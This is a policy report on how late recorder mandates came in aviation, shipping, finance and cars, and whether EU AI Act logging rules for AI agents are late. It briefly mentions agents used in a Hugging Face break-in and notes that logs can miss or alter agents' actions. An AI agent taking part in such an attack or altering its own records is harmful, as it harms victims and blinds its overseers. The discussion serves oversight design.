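The cost per event was therefore less than half the estimate, if the two counts are comparable, but there were more than ten times as many events. Exchanges and brokers disputed who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 method for dividing the costs but left the audit trail in place (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)). The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo's *SEC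 Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). By May 2026, a brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities were challenging another SEC order on the audit trail in the same court.

The system still runs, with a 2026 budget of about $156 million, but its ownership may change. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take direct control of the system, using money from Congress. Brokers would report much the same data as they do now. Current reporting duties continue while the proposal is pending, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. In an August letter, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) said he expected the transition to last until late 2027.

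### Reliability and cost

Unreliable devices are a good explanation for the withdrawal of the 1947 rule. The board could hardly ground airliners for lacking an instrument that manufacturers could not supply in sufficient numbers. This explanation is weaker for later rules. By the time the FAA finished its 25-hour rule, it considered that length "well within" what recorders could do. The trading system was a harder technical problem because nobody had linked that many orders across markets before, and this probably accounts for some of the twelve years it took.

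Cost-benefit tests put recorders at a disadvantage because a recorder does not prevent the accident it records. It helps only if investigators learn something from it, regulators or airlines act on the lesson, and the change prevents a later accident. The cost is much easier to estimate. The FAA calculated that the 25-hour rule would cost $6.6 million a year. The US transport department values preventing one death at roughly $13.7 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it saved one life every two years, but nobody can show in advance that it will.

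The opponents' argument is serious. An airline that spends money on longer recordings cannot spend it on, say, a system that warns pilots when they line up with a taxiway, which might prevent a collision.

Replacing existing equipment costs far more per aircraft. The FAA put the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder in a new aircraft at no more than $5,209, compared with about $25,000 for a replacement unit in an old one. The total depended on a disputed count of the aircraft affected:

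| Who counted | Existing aircraft | Cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | 23,273 | $582 million |
| NTSB | 13,500 | $338 million |
| L3Harris, a recorder manufacturer | 8,243 | $206 million |

L3Harris stood to sell the replacements, so it had a reason to make them look affordable. The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, partly because of these costs and partly because Congress had already dealt with airliners.

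Replacement costs could explain the lags in the table for 25-hour audio and ships, where old equipment got five and eight years longer than new equipment, respectively. The last deadline for existing cargo ships to fit a simplified recorder was July 2010. But replacement costs can't explain why a regulator would delay a rule that applies only to new equipment, or why the 1972 rule let manufacturers keep building older designs with foil recorders.

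### What the people being recorded feared

Of the 114 submissions on the 25-hour proposal, 37 raised privacy. Pilots and their unions had four main objections, and none amounts to a wish to hide mistakes:

- Crews may speak less freely. A junior pilot who worries that an employer will misread a remark may hesitate to question the captain, and that silence could itself cause an accident.
- A 25-hour recording takes in earlier flights that had nothing to do with the incident, which exposes those crews to scrutiny as well.
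- Recordings can leak.
- Prosecutors in some countries have used them against crews, despite international rules meant to keep safety investigations separate from punishment.

The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that it knew of no case in which it had misused one. This does not answer the worry about employers, because the FAA returns the recorder to its owner after an investigation and says it has no authority over what the owner does with the recording.

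Designers tried to address such fears early on. In 1963, Edmund Boniface, an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed, applied for a patent on a cockpit recorder with a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe landing. The switch would protect pilots' privacy on ordinary flights, but a pilot could also use it to erase the only recording of a near miss.

In finance, critics object that the government compels firms to report the trades of millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. A thief or a hostile official could misuse such a database. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* calls the audit trail one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in the financial sector. The original plan included social security numbers and dates of birth. The SEC dropped these in 2020, and it dropped the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025.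 Regulators now have to look up identities elsewhere, including in the electronic blue sheets that the audit trail might have replaced.

In the cases in the table, this opposition seems to have changed what regulators collected more than when they started. The FAA kept the 25-hour requirement despite pilots' objections, and the SEC removed personal details but kept the audit trail. However, these dates would reveal little about opposition that discouraged an agency from proposing a rule at all.

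### Slow rule-making

The clearest evidence that procedure itself causes delay is that rules were slow even when the regulator already agreed. The FAA accepted the Swissair recommendations in March 1999 but took almost six years to publish a proposal. In 1988, Congress gave the railroad regulator 18 months to write its recorder rule, but the regulator took five years.

US agencies generally have to publish a proposal, estimate its costs, invite comments and answer them. These steps can improve a rule. For example, the FAA gave smaller aircraft up to three years to comply after manufacturers explained that those aircraft would need new certification work. But the steps also let agencies delay a rule with little organised support while they do more urgent work. In May 2024 Congress gave new airliners one year to meet the 25-hour requirement, which suggests the technical work did not require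 the five and a half years that had passed since the recommendation.

Another problem with the SEC's audit trail was that the exchanges had to agree on a system none of them had asked for. The SEC now counts 29 co-owners and cites this shared ownership as a reason for taking control of the system.

### Does it take a disaster?

Five of the seven rows list an accident, a market crash or a near miss, but this is weak evidence that those events prompted the rules. Fatal airline crashes were so common in the 1940s and 1950s that a rule adopted in almost any year would have followed one. The *Estonia* sank in 1994, killing 852 people, yet ships had no worldwide recorder requirement until 2002. The 1940s crashes quickly led to a rule, but it was dropped because of a shortage of devices.

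A disaster can probably speed up a rule that officials have already prepared. The trading proposal came out within three weeks of the flash crash. Congress acted four months after the Alaska Airlines accident, when the FAA's proposal was already public. Nobody was hurt in the Air Canada near miss, but it still led to the recommendation for 25 hours of audio.

A late mandate, or none, does not always mean that an industry lacks recorders. Carmakers adopted them voluntarily, without being prompted by any one disaster. General Motors began storing some crash data in 1974 with its early airbags, whose sensors already measured the impact, and other manufacturers later did the same. In 2012 the US road safety agency proposed making recorders compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 after finding that 99.6% of new light vehicles already had one. The agency does regulate what these voluntary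 recorders must store.

### Recorders that never became compulsory

The tables cover only recorders that some government eventually required. They leave out any industry that still has no mandate after 40 years, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is. They also hide causes that prevent a mandate altogether. If fear of surveillance blocks some recorders for good, studying only the successful mandates will make that fear look unimportant.

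Cockpit cameras are an example. The NTSB wanted a crash-protected recorder that would show the whole cockpit, including which controls the pilots used. Grossi notes that the FAA's 2005 proposal included most of the NTSB's other requests but left out the cameras. The 2026 rule covers only sound. If the table included cameras, it would show a lag of more than 20 years with no end date, for the kind of recorder pilots object to most.

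The bias can also work the other way, because histories of recorders focus on famous delays, while recorders that regulators required from the start get little attention.

### A recorder from the first day

UN Regulation 157 is a recorder mandate of that kind. The UN forum that sets common vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020 as its first set of requirements for automated lane-keeping, in which the car itself steers, brakes and accelerates on a motorway. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h. It required every such car to record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer also had to protect these records against tampering. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under it that December.

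There was no lag here, because no car could get approval without the recorder. Most of the usual obstacles were absent. There were no existing cars to refit, and a recorder adds little to the price of a car full of sensors and computers. Manufacturers also needed the regulator's permission to sell the system, so delay hurt them more than it hurt the regulator. They may even have wanted the record, because it can show that a human was driving when a crash happened.

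The requirement is narrow, however. The log shows who or what was in control, but not why the car braked, and it contains no camera footage. The requirement also excludes driver-assistance systems that need constant human attention, such as the version of Tesla's Autopilot involved in the Key Largo crash. The United States, where that crash happened, does not apply the UN regulation.

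## What do the rules on AI logs require, and are they late?

Like UN Regulation 157, the EU's AI Act makes a recorder a condition of sale, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its logging rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. They don't cover most agents, including the one that paid invoice 2217, and don't require anyone to make a log tamper-evident.

### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

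The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. It need not have built the model. A software company that sells a recruitment agent based on another company's model is the provider of that agent. The deployer, or operator, is the organisation that uses the system.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Cobalt, a law firm, gives recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control as examples. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it has a safety role and the product needs an outside assessment.

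| Article | Who has the duty | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Operator | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online guide to the Act, the log has to cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It also has to cover events relevant to the provider's monitoring after the sale and the operator's monitoring during use.

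The rules set minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A recruitment agent has no such minimum, so its provider has to decide whether to record the arguments of each tool call.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* have almost identical retention rules. Both require logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Operators must also monitor the system and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

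Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", which may leave a gap. Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent, an employer runs it, and a third company hosts the model. The host may have the only copy of a reply that the harness rejected without logging. But the host is neither the agent's provider nor its deployer, so neither article seems to require it to keep that copy.

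### The postponement

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

According to the regulation, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that supervise companies were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so another late standard will not delay the rules unless legislators change the dates again.

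Older systems get a further exemption. A recruitment agent put on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and so do later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This resembles the 1972 aviation rule that let airlines keep buying older designs with foil recorders. Software changes more often than aircraft, so many exemptions may end soon. But a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to put off redesigns, and it may argue that replacing the underlying model is not a significant change.

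Some products may end up with different rules. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal protection, and it can limit how Article 12 applies to products under those laws. Machinery now comes under its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to it by August 2028.

### Three agents under the Act

Whether the Act's logging rules apply to an agent depends mainly on what the agent does and whether it is on the market. The Act does not regulate agents as a category. The amending regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for organisations seeking approval to assess AI systems, but this creates no duty to keep logs.

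| Duty | Agent that screens job applicants | General coding agent | Unreleased model under internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in logging (Article 12) | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Only if someone gives it a high-risk use | No |
| Keep logs for six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Yes, for both provider and employer | Only if someone gives it a high-risk use | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | The model's developer may have to | Probably not |

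A recruitment agent can fall outside the high-risk class if its provider shows that it does not materially influence hiring decisions. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* says this is hard to argue for an agent that acts on the results of its own tool calls. The exception also does not apply to systems that profile people, as those that rank applicants usually do.

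Six months may be too short for this agent. If it misreads an applicant's degree in January and the applicant learns of this in September, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the record. The three articles also give the applicant no right to see the log.

These articles don't require logs for a general coding agent or for the agent that pays invoices. That can change with how the agent is used. For example, a company that adapts a coding agent to rank job applicants by their sample programs takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties under another part of the Act.

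The third case matters because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and secure their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The Act also largely exempts testing and development before release.

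If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, Article 55 may have applied to that model's small part in the attack. But the article's duty to report incidents is different from a duty to keep a full log of what each agent did.

### What the articles leave open

Articles 12, 19 and 26 contain no requirements on four matters that affect whether a log can serve as evidence:

| Matter | What a firm could do without breaking an explicit rule in these articles |
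|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | Keep the log in an ordinary file that an administrator can edit |
| Independent records | Let the harness write the only record |
| Crash survival | Store the only copy on the agent's own disk and accept some loss after a crash |
| Outside custody | Keep every record in-house |

If its only disk broke, such a firm would lose the six months of logs it must keep, and an authority might find the arrangement unsuited to the system's purpose. Article 15, on cybersecurity, also requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their behaviour. An authority might read this as covering attacks on the log, but an operator that edits its own log is not an outsider.

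Business records that somebody could have altered unnoticed can still help as evidence when they match a bank statement or another independent record, so Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that such a log has no value as evidence. The author, who is building log-signing software, also suggests that signing each action with a key outside the agent's reach would satisfy the purpose of Article 12. Signing would help show whether logged actions had been altered, but not whether every action had been logged.

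The amended Act gives one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, stronger access to records, with powers close to those of an air-accident investigator. The office now supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the office can order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Its inspectors can copy records and seal premises, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to answer.

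### Law, standards and drafts

Several documents on AI logs contain the words "must" or "shall", but only some of them are law.

| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Effect on a firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, with delayed start dates | Fines for breaches once the rules apply |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard on AI logging | Draft, open to comments | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging | Final draft | None, unless a contract requires it |
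| IETF drafts on agent logs and identity | Work in progress | None, unless a contract requires them |

The European standard would make compliance easier to prove. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. Firms can also comply in other ways. CEN, a European standards body, opened the draft to comments on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date, according to an online standards shop's listing of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The listing gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. That would leave firms about six months before the Annex III rules apply, or less if the EU takes time to cite the standard.

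The draft goes further than Article 12 in some respects. It has sections on storage, retention and log protection. If a possible harm is irreversible, firms have to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a provider could log a missing approval as an event.

Other definitions in the draft are less helpful to an outsider. It defines "integrity" as both accuracy and completeness, which need different safeguards. It defines "traceability" as the ability of an authority or the provider to check whether the system worked as the version on the market should, within its intended purpose. A recruitment agent could pass that check even if it misread an applicant's degree.

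VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI logging more generally. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was still listed at that stage in September. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page showed a German version in preparation. An earlier listing of the European version, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, gave a publication date in June 2027.

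The IETF drafts have the least authority. Zhao and colleagues explain that "MUST" in such a draft sets a condition for software that claims to follow the draft, not a legal duty. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained a similar sentence, but the final Article 12(2) lists the three purposes instead. A firm that relied on Sharif's summary would therefore misunderstand its legal duties.

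### US laws and the White House accord

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but neither law requires developers to log what agents do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It goes further than the EU rules by also covering some risks from models that a developer uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 may differ from California's law, so a company that may fall under it should check the final text for record-keeping duties.

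President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, but it is voluntary and unenforceable, so it creates no legal duty to keep logs. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask for an agent's logs but would have no legal power under the accord to obtain them.

US authorities have instead sought records after an incident. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. These steps can protect existing logs but cannot supply missing entries.

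### How late is the European rule?

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, included an article on record-keeping. The Act became law in 2024, and the first compliance date has been postponed to December 2027. The time from proposal to compliance will be about six and a half years, close to the seven-year median for recorders in other industries. Without the postponement, it would have been just over five years.

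By this measure, the EU is not unusually late with its rule for high-risk systems. But the rule may suit agents poorly, because hardly anyone used agents based on language models in 2021. General coding agents and internal tests have no compliance date.

### The case for an early mandate

The best argument for acting early is that nobody can recreate lost evidence. If an employer's recruitment agent treats applicants unfairly in 2026 and leaves no useful records, a rule that starts in December 2027 will not help those applicants. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and require companies to publish what their engineers asked of agents and what the agents did.

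Many firms already keep logs to find faults, and courts can order them to preserve these logs, as opponents can point out. But logs with common debugging defaults leave out the arguments passed and results returned, which a dispute may depend on. Publishing full records, as Delangue proposes, could expose customers' data and working attack methods. Keeping the records and giving investigators access would preserve the evidence with less exposure.

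Supporters also argue that adding a recorder later costs more. In aviation, a replacement recorder for an existing aircraft costs about five times the extra price of fitting a new aircraft with one that records for longer. Help Net Security warns that software teams that wait may have to add logging in a hurry.

Software is usually cheaper to change than an aircraft, and a firm that builds its log before the standard is published may have to rebuild it. A small change, such as renaming a field, can take an afternoon, but moving the log out of the agent's reach can mean changing accounts, passwords and network connections throughout a system. It therefore makes sense to require that move first.

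### The case for waiting

The postponement reflects the argument that formats are unsettled. A provider that followed one of today's drafts might have to change its software within a year, and regulators would receive logs that no common tool could read. But an investigator can work with an unfamiliar format if the important facts are there, because software can convert field names later but nothing can restore an account number that was never logged.

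Privacy is a more lasting objection. A recruitment agent's full log contains applicants' employment histories and perhaps health details, and a longer retention period gives thieves more time to steal it. A law could reduce this risk by covering only actions with serious effects, requiring encryption and limiting who may read the log. Some risk would remain because the details that explain a decision are often personal.

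Small firms worry about cost. Storage is cheap for most agents, but somebody has to decide what to log, check that the logging works and prove to an authority that it does. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the gaps it expects in small firms' preparations. Firms also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. For small firms, and now also for somewhat larger ones, the lower of the two applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000.

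If vendors built suitable logging into their products, small customers would have less to do. Exempting all small firms seems worse, because a three-person company can run an agent that screens thousands of applicants. The law could base the logging duty on the harm an agent could do instead of the size of the firm.

The last objection is that firms may comply without producing useful records. IAPP describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when an authority would need to know who could intervene and what happened when something went wrong. A log is similarly unhelpful if it shows that an agent ran but not what it did. Detailed rules about which fields a log must contain might not help, since a firm can fill every field and still leave out whole actions. A firm with poor records would find it harder to pass a test of whether someone can reconstruct real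 events from its log.

### Outcomes before formats

A duty introduced in stages could answer several of these objections. It would first require results that firms can achieve with existing tools, and would require the common format only once the standards are stable.

| Stage | What the firm must do | What it can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Record serious actions with their arguments, results and approvals, and store the records where the agent cannot change them | Field names and software |
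| A year later | Give checkpoints to an outsider and pass a yearly reconstruction test | The witness and the method |
| Once standards are stable | Be able to export the records in a common format | How it stores them internally |

The duty would depend on what an agent can do, such as spend money, reject an applicant or reach another organisation's systems. It would therefore cover a dangerous internal test as well as a product on sale, but not an agent that only tidies a programmer's files.

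In the reconstruction test, an auditor would choose actions from records outside the agent's log, such as bank statements or rejection letters, and ask the firm for the matching log entries. If 10% of the actions had no entry, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one such action. The test would work less well for actions that leave no trace elsewhere.

One precedent is the US securities rule that lets brokers use any suitable system if its audit trail allows them to recreate the original record. But regulators already inspect brokers regularly, and most operators of AI agents have no such supervisor. A regulator would probably have to begin with a few dangerous uses.

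A more serious objection is that Article 12 already sets the purposes of logs before their formats, and the EU still postponed it because the standards were late. Its purposes are so broad that a firm cannot easily tell whether its log is good enough. A staged duty would have to be more specific. For example, it could require a firm to produce, within five working days, the amount, recipient and approval for any payment an agent made in the past year. The accounts department could test this on invoice 2217 without waiting for a standard.
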